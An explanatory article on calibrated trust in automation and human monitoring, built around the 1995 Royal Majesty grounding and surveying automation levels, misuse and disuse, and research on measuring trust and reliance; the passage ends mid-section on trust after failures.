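# Calibrated trust in automation and human monitoring on the way to full autonomy

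## What do trust, reliance and levels of automation mean?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Automation is rarely perfect, so someone usually has to decide how much to rely on it and notice when it goes wrong. People have long faced this problem in cockpits, ships and industrial control rooms, and now face it with driverless cars and AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out long tasks. In one of the field's standard cases, a cruise ship ran aground in good weather with nearly all of its equipment working.

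On the evening of 10 June 1995 the Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, struck a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from there, in the shipping lanes. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to an antenna cable. At 12:52 on 9 June, about 52 minutes after departure, the cable of the ship's GPS receiver worked loose from its connector. Apart from a brief recovery a quarter of an hour later, the receiver had no satellite data for the rest of the voyage. It switched, as its makers intended, to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. It also chirped for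 one second and showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot kept steering by these positions while wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west, because its designers had not programmed it to read the signal that marked the positions as invalid.

Several checks could have caught this. The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also doing dead reckoning from the same speed and heading, the two positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm stayed silent. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the true position at the site of the grounding, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned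 earlier. However, nobody was deliberately comparing it with the GPS. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero, which made it useless.

On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar echo about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the lanes, but did not confirm it by eye. The echo was probably from a different buoy. The second officer never found the next buoy, but told the master he had seen it because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action.

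The failure went unnoticed for about 33½ hours, according to the clock times in the report. The report's text gives "more than 34 hours", which fits a count from the noon departure. Lee and See's research review, *Trust in automation*, gives 24 hours. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first among the probable causes. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the information in front of him.

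### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

"Overreliance" sounds like another word for too much trust, and in ordinary speech it often is. Researchers keep the two apart.

Lee and See use "automation" to mean technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation authority, adds that a person previously carried out the function. Both definitions are broad enough to cover the Royal Majesty's autopilot and also its GPS receiver, which did not steer the ship.

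Trust is the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It is irrelevant where nothing depends on the agent or the outcome is certain. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's use of a machine when fully understanding it is impractical. For example, a watch officer cannot work through the logic of a navigation system before each use, so trust in the system substitutes for that knowledge.

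Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation do the task or following its advice. It comes in degrees because most systems have several modes, and a person may use only some of them.

Earlier authors had defined trust inconsistently. Some called it an expectation, and others the state of being vulnerable. The most widely used definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See sort these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. A person forms beliefs about the machine from experience or from what others report. Trust is the attitude, a partly emotional evaluation of those beliefs. Trust may lead to an intention to rely on the machine and then, if circumstances permit, to actual reliance.

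The officers' testimony can be matched to this chain, with some guesswork. They had seen the GPS work well for about three and a half years (belief), and they seem to have thought it better than the other instruments (attitude). The second officer's practice was to treat Loran-C as a backup rather than a check (intention). Hour after hour, he and the others copied GPS coordinates onto the chart (behaviour).

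Reliance is poor evidence of trust because other factors affect the later links of the chain. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. An overworked operator may hand a task to a machine he or she does not much trust. An investigator who sees only the behaviour cannot tell whether it reflects trust or one of these other factors, and they call for different remedies. Better information about a machine's faults may change someone's trust in it, but it does little for a person who relies on the machine for lack of time. Whether strong trust is a fault depends on its calibration, meaning how closely it matches what the machine can do.

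Monitoring means checking whether an automated system is working properly, so as to intervene if it is not. People can monitor a system while relying on it. For example, an officer can leave the steering to the autopilot all night and still check its position against a second instrument every half hour. The hourly plotting on the Royal Majesty was worthless as a check on the GPS because the plotted positions came from the GPS, although the master seems to have regarded it as monitoring.

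### Supervisory control

The ship's officers were doing what engineers call supervisory control. A person sets the goal, a machine with its own sensors and computer does the work for a while, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) discussed this arrangement at length for remotely controlled undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Dividing the work between person and machine was the practical solution at the time, because divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and engineers could not yet build a robot that would handle unfamiliar jobs on the seabed alone.

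Suppose a mechanical arm has to take a nut off a bolt under water. The operator guides the arm to the nut once and records the position. A short program then makes the arm grip the nut, turn it half a turn, and pull. If the pull meets resistance, the arm lets go and turns the nut again. The operator starts the program and watches. If the arm slips, the operator can press a stop button or take manual control and finish the job.

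The person still plans, gives orders, monitors and intervenes, but no longer does the turning. As the machine runs for longer between orders, monitoring takes up more of the job. In their manual, the makers of the Royal Majesty's autopilot called the navigator an "overseer" of the ship's progress and of the equipment, and warned that he might lose interest if the system ran faultlessly. They advised considering automating the supervision as well before that happened.

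### Ten levels, four stages, six driving levels

Supervisory control ranges from a computer that makes suggestions to one that hardly needs a person. The best-known scale for grading these arrangements has ten levels and originated in Sheridan and Verplank's report. The table follows the later version printed in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), a NASA report on cockpit automation. The last column is an inference from the levels, which cover only who chooses, who acts and who informs whom.

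| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do about an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes all decisions | Notice and correct it, unaided |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | Choose another course |
| 3 | Offers some alternatives | Choose another course, including one not on offer |
| 4 | Offers one alternative | Turn it down |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Withhold approval |
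| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Veto before time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Repair the result |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Ask, then repair the result |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it chooses to | Repair whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing, within the scheme |

Up to level 5 nothing happens without a person, so that person must both watch and respond. At level 6 the person has a limited time to respond. From level 7 the person hears about an action only afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 nobody under the scheme has the task of catching a failure. Real equipment does not always fit a single level. When the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, it acted and then gave notice, which is level 7. For an officer at the main console, who could hardly hear the chirp or read the screen,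 it was closer to level 8, because he would have had to go and look.

The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. Endsley and Kaber published a different ten-level scale in 1999, and Mosier and colleagues point out that its level 7 resembles level 3 on Sheridan's scale.

A single number hides which part of a task the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the task into stages and graded each one separately. There are four:

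- acquiring information
- analysing it
- deciding what to do
- carrying out the action

A machine might alert a pilot, then suggest a diagnosis, then issue a command such as "climb", and finally perform the climb itself. The amount of automation can also vary within a stage. At the deciding stage, the machine may list options or issue a single command, and at the last stage it may wait for the pilot's consent or act without it.

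Later researchers combined the two dimensions into a "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more within a stage or covers later stages. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, illustrate this with alarms. An alarm that identifies the particular problem has a higher degree of automation than a general alarm, and one that also recommends a response has a higher degree still. The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of judgment. Manzey and colleagues count alarms as analysis, whereas Mosier and colleagues put them under perception, the first stage.

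The person has to watch for different things at each stage. When the machine gathers information, the person must check whether it has missed or misread something. When it makes a diagnosis, the person must check that against the raw data. When it gives advice, the person must check the advice before anyone follows it, and when it acts automatically, someone must be able to stop it. The model does not specify who responds to a failure, but by default it is whoever handles the next stage that is not automated. On the Royal Majesty, ordinary steering had no such stage. The fault arose in acquiring information, and the map display and autopilot then worked correctly with wrong positions. The model does not establish how a higher degree of automation affects a person's ability to take over, which has to be tested by experiment.

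The usual scale for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. The current edition, dated September 2026, has six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the driving | Who must respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained part of the driving | Driver | Driver |
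| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver, continually | Driver |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver, continually | Driver |
| 3 | All driving, under defined conditions | System; the user must notice an alert or an evident malfunction | User, by driving |
| 4 | All driving, under defined conditions | System | System |
| 5 | All driving, in all conditions in which humans can drive | System | System |

Of the three schemes, only this one includes the response to failure in its definitions. The person's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3, where they no longer have to watch the road but must still take over when needed. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the Level 3 user must be receptive to a request to intervene and to relevant vehicle failures, take over in good time, and decide whether and how to bring the car to a safe state, such as a stop. At Level 4 the system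 must limit the risk without the user's help, but only within the conditions it was designed for.

A level describes the role that the design gives each party, regardless of what they actually do. In SAE International's example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car, so one car may run at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment. SAE's document is a set of definitions, not a safety standard, so a Level 4 system may be worse at driving than a Level 2 system with an attentive driver.

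### The objection to a single scale

In each of these schemes, the person's share shrinks as the machine's share grows. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects that this treats human control and automation as opposites, when a good design can have plenty of both. The objection applies to the SAE levels and to the four stages, which Shneiderman thinks refine the ten levels but keep full autonomy as the goal. Sheridan, too, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

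Shneiderman proposes separate axes for human control and automation. A surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer cuts is high on both. Airbags and pacemakers are high on automation and low on human control, piano playing is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. Either automation or human control can be excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which depended on a single sensor and which Boeing left out of the pilots' manual. Letting a pilot engage reverse thrust in mid-air would be too much human control, so designers block that action.

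The grounding of the Royal Majesty supports the objection. The NTSB concluded that it might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. This additional automation would have given the officers more control over the ship's course.

But the objection is stronger against treating the levels as steps for designers to climb than against using them to describe systems. Shneiderman accepts that an airbag leaves no time for human control, so the trade-off is real in that case. It also holds for steering and braking in a Level 4 car, even if the passenger picks the destination and can ask the car to stop. One still needs to know a car's level to know who has to act when its sensors fail.

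## Why does good use of automation depend on well-calibrated trust?

People who share a task with a machine have to keep deciding how much of it to leave to the machine, and they can leave too much or too little. Lee and See cite pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so reduced their benefits. More trust would have helped the mill operators, but it would have made the pilots even less likely to take over.

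Researchers therefore aim for trust that matches what the machine can do, and usually credit the idea to a 1987 paper by Muir. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of automated driving, credits Muir with a strict version in which trust exactly reflects a system's capabilities and performance.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See illustrate calibration with a graph that plots a person's trust in a machine against the machine's capability. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

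Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose one machine is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and a person expects 78% from the first and 82% from the second. Their resolution is poor, because their trust differs by only 4 points when capability differs by 35. Someone who expects 64% and 99% overtrusts both machines a little but has good resolution.

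Specificity is the degree to which trust depends on the particular function or moment rather than on the system as a whole. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each component or mode according to its own abilities. With high temporal specificity, a person adjusts their trust as the machine's capability changes from moment to moment, for example with the weather.

The officers of the Royal Majesty needed both. The autopilot held the course it was given, so they could trust the steering, but they should have stopped trusting the GPS positions once the antenna cable had worked loose. Their long-run trust in the GPS was nearly right. It had worked well for about three and a half years, and the fault lasted 33½ hours, roughly a thousandth of that time.

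People's trust can be functionally specific, at least in the laboratory. Lee and See report that when one automatic controller in a simulated plant developed a fault, operators did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. How specific their trust becomes depends on their goals and the information they get.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual terms for bad use of automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. According to Lee and See, overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse.

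Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, describe a case of disuse. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, partly by hand and partly with automatic controllers. When disturbances impaired manual control, very few switched to automatic control. The others continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, so they were not simply slow to change.

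According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a condition is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm detects it 99% of the time but also goes off in 5% of normal checks. In 100,000 checks, there will be 99 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. The alarm is about 95% accurate, but only one alarm in 51 is real, so people will probably learn to ignore it.

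Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers automate functions, and managers introduce the automation, without properly considering how it will affect human performance. Operators are then often left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse. A manager might install the alarm above and find that staff ignore it, or might cut staff after buying a decision aid, leaving the rest no time to check its output. Teaching staff to trust these machines appropriately would not solve either problem, because other people's choices caused them.

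### When is it right to rely on a machine?

Suppose that in a given case the machine has probability *m* of being right and the person has probability *h*. The chance of an error is 1 − *m* if the person relies on the machine and 1 − *h* if they don't. If all errors are equally bad and nothing else matters, the person should rely on the machine when *m* is greater than *h*.

The rule compares two quantities, so good use depends on people's judgment of themselves as well as of the machine, and their judgment of themselves can be biased. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation whose performance was based on their own behaviour and exactly as good as theirs.

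The rule also has to be applied case by case. Imagine a machine that is right in 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and a person who is right in 80% of both. Easy cases make up 60% of the total. Out of 100 cases, the numbers right are:

| Strategy | Easy cases (60) | Hard cases (40) | All cases (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person always decides | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Always rely on the machine | 57 | 24 | 81 |
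| Rely only in easy cases | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Rely only in hard cases | 48 | 24 | 72 |

Suppose a machine is right 81% of the time overall, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person knows the machine's overall accuracy but cannot tell easy cases from hard ones, they should always rely on it. Their trust is then perfectly accurate on average, and they get one more case in 100 right than they would alone. If they could also tell the easy cases from the hard ones, they would get another eight right.

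Sorting need not be perfect to beat always relying on the machine. A person who correctly recognises a fraction *s* of the cases of each kind scores 72 + 17*s*. Sorting by coin toss gives 80.5, slightly worse than always relying. Sorting breaks even at about 53% correct, and a person who sorts 80% correctly scores 85.6. Someone who could tell in every case whether they or the machine was right would score about 96, provided the two make their errors independently.

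Resolution is only valuable if the machine's reliability varies in a way that people can recognise. A machine that was right in 81% of both easy and hard cases would have the same average, but telling easy cases from hard ones would not raise the score above 81. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better because people can understand it, although they leave the question to further research. For example, a machine that is right in 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones averages only 74%. But if its limits are plain enough that people use it only in easy cases, the joint score is 86, which is higher than with the better machine when people cannot see that machine's limits.

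People must also be able to act on well-calibrated trust. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) contrast decision aids, whose advice the user can accept or reject each time, with systems that take over the whole task, as in some automated driving. Users can only accept or reject the second kind of system as a whole, so finely calibrated trust is of little use to them.

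Errors usually differ in how much harm they do. If a machine's error does harm *M* and a person's error does harm *H*, the person should rely on the machine when (1 − *m*)*M* is less than (1 − *h*)*H*. In the easy cases the machine errs 5% of the time and the person 20%, so the person should rely on the machine unless its errors are more than four times as harmful, as they could be if they were much harder to notice and undo. In the hard cases the machine errs twice as often as the person, so the person should rely on it only if the person's own errors are more than twice as harmful.

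The comparison should also count the effort of doing the job by hand as a drawback of leaving it to the person. If all errors are equally harmful, using the machine makes sense even in the hard cases when the effort of deciding by hand is more than a fifth as bad as an error. What looks like misuse may therefore be a sensible way to save effort.

Whether to answer an alarm also depends on how harmful each possible error is. With 4,995 false alarms to 99 true ones, responding is worthwhile if missing a real danger is more than about 50 times as bad as responding unnecessarily. That is likely true of an engine fire, so ignoring a fire alarm would be disuse even though the alarm is nearly always false. Ignoring an alarm for a minor fault may be the right policy.

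### Is calibrated trust a prerequisite?

Writers on automation often treat calibrated trust as a prerequisite for appropriate reliance. Lee and See make the weaker claim that trust guides reliance but does not determine it.

People rely on trust when they don't fully understand a machine, so if their overall sense of what it is good for is wrong, they will tend to use it wrongly. Lee and See therefore expect trust to matter most with complex, imperfect automation in changing conditions, and less in stable workplaces that run by fixed procedures.

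Accurate trust in the machine is not enough, however, partly because operators' self-confidence also matters. The doctoral dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments that tracked how people's ratings of trust and self-confidence changed as they ran the simulated pasteurisation plant. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. The biases, which corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, explained part of this variation, so these figures do not measure the effect of trust alone.

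Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and automatic control in the reverse case. Lee and See report a similar pattern among drivers with an imperfect navigation aid. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were confident of finding their own way. An operator could therefore judge a machine perfectly and still underuse it because of overconfidence in their own skill. Workload and lack of time can also lead to poor reliance even when trust is accurate.

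Calibrated trust is not strictly necessary either. In the worked example, a person who expects the machine to be right in 99% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones is wrong about both figures, badly so for the hard cases. But 99% is above the person's own 80% and 30% is below it, so the person relies on the machine only in the easy cases, which is the best choice, and scores 89. A person who knows only the exact average of 81% scores 81. To rely well, people need to know whether the machine is more likely than they are to be right in a given case, and their trust can be quite inaccurate without changing that answer.

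Rules can also produce correct reliance. An employer might tell staff to use the machine only in easy cases. On the Royal Majesty, a standing order to compare the GPS with Loran-C every hour would probably have exposed the fault if the officers had followed it, whatever they thought of the GPS. Where there is no time for a person to decide, some researchers propose giving the machine the final authority, so the operator's trust at that moment makes no difference. But whoever writes the rule or assigns the authority still has to judge what the machine can do. The need for calibration then moves from the operator to the designer or manager, who may have better data and more time.

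Good use of automation usually depends on well-calibrated trust, but not always. Someone who has to decide case by case whether to rely on automation, without a good rule to follow, will usually choose better if their trust is accurate and specific.

### How do researchers measure calibration?

To measure calibration, a researcher needs to know both how much a person trusts a machine and how good the machine is, but many studies measure only trust. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 experiments on trust calibration, published from 1992 onwards, and excluded various studies of medical systems because they tried to raise users' trust regardless of what the systems could do. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, similarly criticizes the fact that much research still asks people for one overall rating of trust, although calibration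 is a relation between trust and actual capability.

Trust is usually measured with questionnaires, behaviour or both. In a questionnaire, participants rate their agreement with statements about the system. Sixteen of the 96 studies used a scale by Jian and colleagues, while some relied on a single question. Behavioural measures include how often people follow the machine's advice and how well they perform with it. A few researchers also recorded eye movements or brain activity.

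In the most common test of calibration, one group works with a reliable system and another with a less reliable one. Researchers count trust as calibrated if the first group trusts its system more. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this shows only that trust is higher for the more reliable system. Both groups might still trust their system far too much.

Other researchers vary the automation's reliability and calculate how closely each person's trust follows it. This is closer to the definition of calibration, but trust that moves in the right direction can still change too much or too little.

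A stricter method, used in 18 of the studies, is to work out the ideal behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. In one study, by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images. They could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could calculate from the aid's reliability how many images a participant ought to delegate. In one example, delegating 18 counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. However, a participant who delegates 18 images may do so to save work, not because they trust the aid too much.

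Trust questionnaires and reliability figures also use different units. If someone rates their trust in a machine at 5 out of 7 and the machine is right 80% of the time, nobody can say whether the two match. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes an experiment that would put trust, reliance and capability on comparable numerical scales. In the experiment's game, a player and a robot sort puzzle pieces from a conveyor belt, and the robot can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. The player decides what share of the work to give the robot, and after every 20 pieces the game stops for a question about trust. The paper presents the design without results.

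Another approach is to give questionnaire scores a fixed interpretation. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos about face recognition for policing (711 people) or for payments (227 people). Participants filled in a nine-item trust scale and picked a phrase to describe their trust, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". The researchers used the phrases to divide the scale scores into ranges, treating the lowest range as a sign of undertrust and the highest as a sign of possible overtrust.

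Such ranges may help to flag extreme attitudes before people use a system, as Beltrão and colleagues intend. But the ranges cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because the participants never used the systems and the study did not measure how well the systems worked. Moderately high trust would be too high for a bad face-recognition system and too low for an almost perfect one.

### Why can questionnaires and behaviour disagree?

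How much people say they trust automation can differ from how much they rely on it, even if both are measured accurately. An overall trust rating averages over functions and occasions, whereas each act of reliance concerns one case. Reliance also depends on workload, convenience and the available alternatives.

Lee and See mention research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to disuse the automated aids. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found the opposite mismatch among students, who trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. They rated the experts higher on knowledge and credibility but found AI socially easier to turn to. Because this study used think-aloud sessions and interviews, its evidence is better at suggesting why trust and reliance differ than at showing how often they do.

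Observing how people use automation cannot replace asking them about it, or vice versa. If students over-rely on AI because it is easier to approach than a teacher, researchers can detect the over-reliance by observing them and use their answers to help explain it.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

People still often confuse trust with reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that neither trust ratings nor the amount of reliance shows whether people rely on AI appropriately. Suppose two people each receive 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right, and each follows 80. One follows exactly the 80 right ones, while the other follows 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. They rely on the advice to the same extent and may report the same trust, but only the first can tell good advice from bad.

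Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance directly. The older approach counts over-reliance, when people accept wrong advice, and under-reliance, when they reject correct advice, but it cannot distinguish someone the AI misled from someone who would have made the same mistake alone.

So in 20 of the 22 experiments, participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. This design allows two finer measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the right answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI both start out right or both start out wrong, because those cases are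 of little use in judging how well the person chooses between their own answer and the AI's.

These measures still depend on hindsight. In the worked example, the best strategy gives 11 wrong answers in 100. If the cases were yes-or-no questions, the older approach would class all 11 as over-reliance or under-reliance, although nobody who knew only whether a case was easy or hard could have done better. Three of the 11 come from following the machine in easy cases, where it was much more likely than the person to be right. A fair test would compare people's results with the best they could have achieved with the information they had. Guo and colleagues proposed such a benchmark, based on statistical decision theory, in 2024.

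The results of such experiments may also not apply to work outside the laboratory. In 20 of the 22, the participants were laypeople or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. None of the 96 studies in the earlier survey by Wischnewski and colleagues took place in the field.

### Does a focus on trust get in the way?

Benk and Sokol (2026) make a more radical criticism in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They agree that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by how often users follow the AI. But they also doubt that calibration is the right goal for many of the decisions in which people now use AI.

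One example is a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path, correctly identifying it as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was justified in trusting the tool's measurement of distance, but that does not show that taking the left path was a good decision.

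Benk and Sokol argue that calibration presupposes a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the AI, and a fixed set of goals and options. Decision theorists call problems like this "small worlds". In a "large world", people may not know all the options or possible consequences, and their preferences may change as they think, perhaps under the AI's influence. Relying on AI advice is only one way to deal with that uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to lift, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people work out their goals and options and choose a way of deciding, so that the person and the AI can compare their views of the problem and adjust to each other. They argue that this can't happen if the user can only accept or reject a recommendation.

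Benk and Sokol reject the reply that calibration only needs a better formal theory, such as the benchmark by Guo and colleagues. They argue that the benchmark assumes known values for the outcomes, so it works only once someone has settled what the problem is. They concede that their own view faces a difficulty, because people naturally judge decisions by results, and few would call the hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning behind it.

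Their title is stronger than their argument supports. They offer no experiment in which attention to trust made cooperation worse, and they say they do not consider trust irrelevant. Functional specificity also covers part of the hiker's problem, because someone who trusted the tool on distance, but not on safety in a storm, would have had a reason to look for other advice. Such trust would still not have settled whether to choose a path at all or wait for the fog to lift. The objection has much less force for a ship's position or an engine alarm, where the system can be factually right or wrong.

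## How does trust in a machine form, go wrong and get corrected?

Nobody can see directly how trustworthy a machine is, so people infer it from what they know about the machine. Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that three kinds of information matter here, and Lee and See built their own account on them:

- Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliably and predictably it achieves the operator's goals.
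- Process is how the machine works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that.

After years of good service from the GPS, the officers of the Royal Majesty had ample evidence of performance, but knowledge of process would have served them better. If they had understood that the autopilot's alarm could fail to sound while the ship's position was wrong, they would have had a reason to check the Loran-C.

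People also infer one kind of information from another. An operator who sees a controller hold the right temperature for a month may conclude that its algorithm is sound, and one who knows what the designers wanted may guess how the controller will behave. Lee and See argue that trust suffers when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator observes. They also think trust is fragile when it is based on only one kind of information, which may explain why trust in automation survives some failures and collapses after others.

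Research on trust between people uses a similar trio: ability, integrity and benevolence. Benevolence is the hardest to apply to machines, which have no goodwill, so Lee and See replace it with the designers' intentions. Muir expected trust in machines to develop as it does between partners, first from predictability, then from dependability, and finally from faith, but a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray found the reverse order. Lee and See point out that the operators had read a description of the machine's purpose, which gave them grounds for faith before they saw it run. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. The order is probably not fixed and may depend largely on what people learn first.

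According to Lee and See, people not only reason about a machine but also judge it by the category it seems to belong to, and react emotionally when it meets or violates their expectations. Other people's opinions also affect how they respond to it. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues, false alarms made participants slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this.

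### How does reliance change what people learn?

Lee and See describe trust as part of a loop. Trust affects whether a person relies on the machine, and reliance affects what the machine does and what the person sees of it. This changes the person's beliefs about the machine, which in turn change their trust in it.

Distrust can persist because operators who stop using a machine no longer see how it performs. If an operator switches off a faulty controller and runs the plant by hand, they won't see the controller working after engineers repair it, so their trust stays low. They need some other reason to try it again, such as a colleague's recommendation or an order. But someone who trusts a machine too much keeps using it, so they have a chance to see it fail.

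A person who distrusts a decision aid, though, can still see its advice and track how often it is right, even while ignoring it. In the fourth experiment of his dissertation, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. This extra monitoring gives people more evidence about the machine, as long as it stays on.

Trust can also reduce the evidence people gather about a machine. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe a loop in which correct advice raises trust, so people check less. If nothing bad happens, they have saved effort, which reinforces the habit, and they check even less. The more reliable the machine, the longer this can go on. Failures drive a second loop that lowers trust and increases checking, but only if people notice them.

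### What happens to trust after a failure?

In the classic study of how trust in a machine changes, Lee and Moray (1992) tracked operators' trust from trial to trial as faults disturbed a simulated pasteurisation plant. A single fault could lower trust considerably, but trust recovered if the plant then ran without faults for long enough. The first experiment in Lee's dissertation used both temporary and lasting faults, and both kinds continued to affect trust for several trials.

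Lee and Moray also fitted an equation to the changes in trust. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), which adapted the equation for fighter pilots, reports that it used four sizes of fault and included events from no further back than the previous trial. Adding events from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. But if trust in each trial depends on trust in the one before, an older fault still affects trust, though less with every trial.

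Reichenbach and colleagues tested how good and bad experiences combine. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid offered a diagnosis of each fault, which the students could check against the raw data before accepting it. The researchers warned all the students that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students later received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

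Of the two groups of students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, the one with no early failure trusted the aid more and more over the first three half-hour blocks. A single wrong diagnosis at the end then cut that group's trust to slightly below its starting level. In the other group, trust fell sharply after the early failure and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the first group's level. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

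The early failure also affected students' behaviour. Nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail earlier (20.4%) followed its wrong advice at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Whether they had received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses made no significant difference. In the long-running groups, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the data needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, and the others looked at 92.0%. This gap showed no sign of narrowing over two hours, even as trust recovered, so the failure seems to have left a habit of checking that did not depend on trust staying low.

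### Does the first failure matter most?

These results suggest that it does, but a driving experiment at Ulm University suggests the opposite. Thirty-one people rode in a simulated Level 3 car and repeatedly rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Trust dipped briefly and recovered after the car's first request to take over, but the second request lowered it for longer. Among drivers whose car had not malfunctioned, the average rating fell from 5.51 to 5.21 at the first request and from 5.72 to 5.12 at the second, and was 5.02 at the last measurement.

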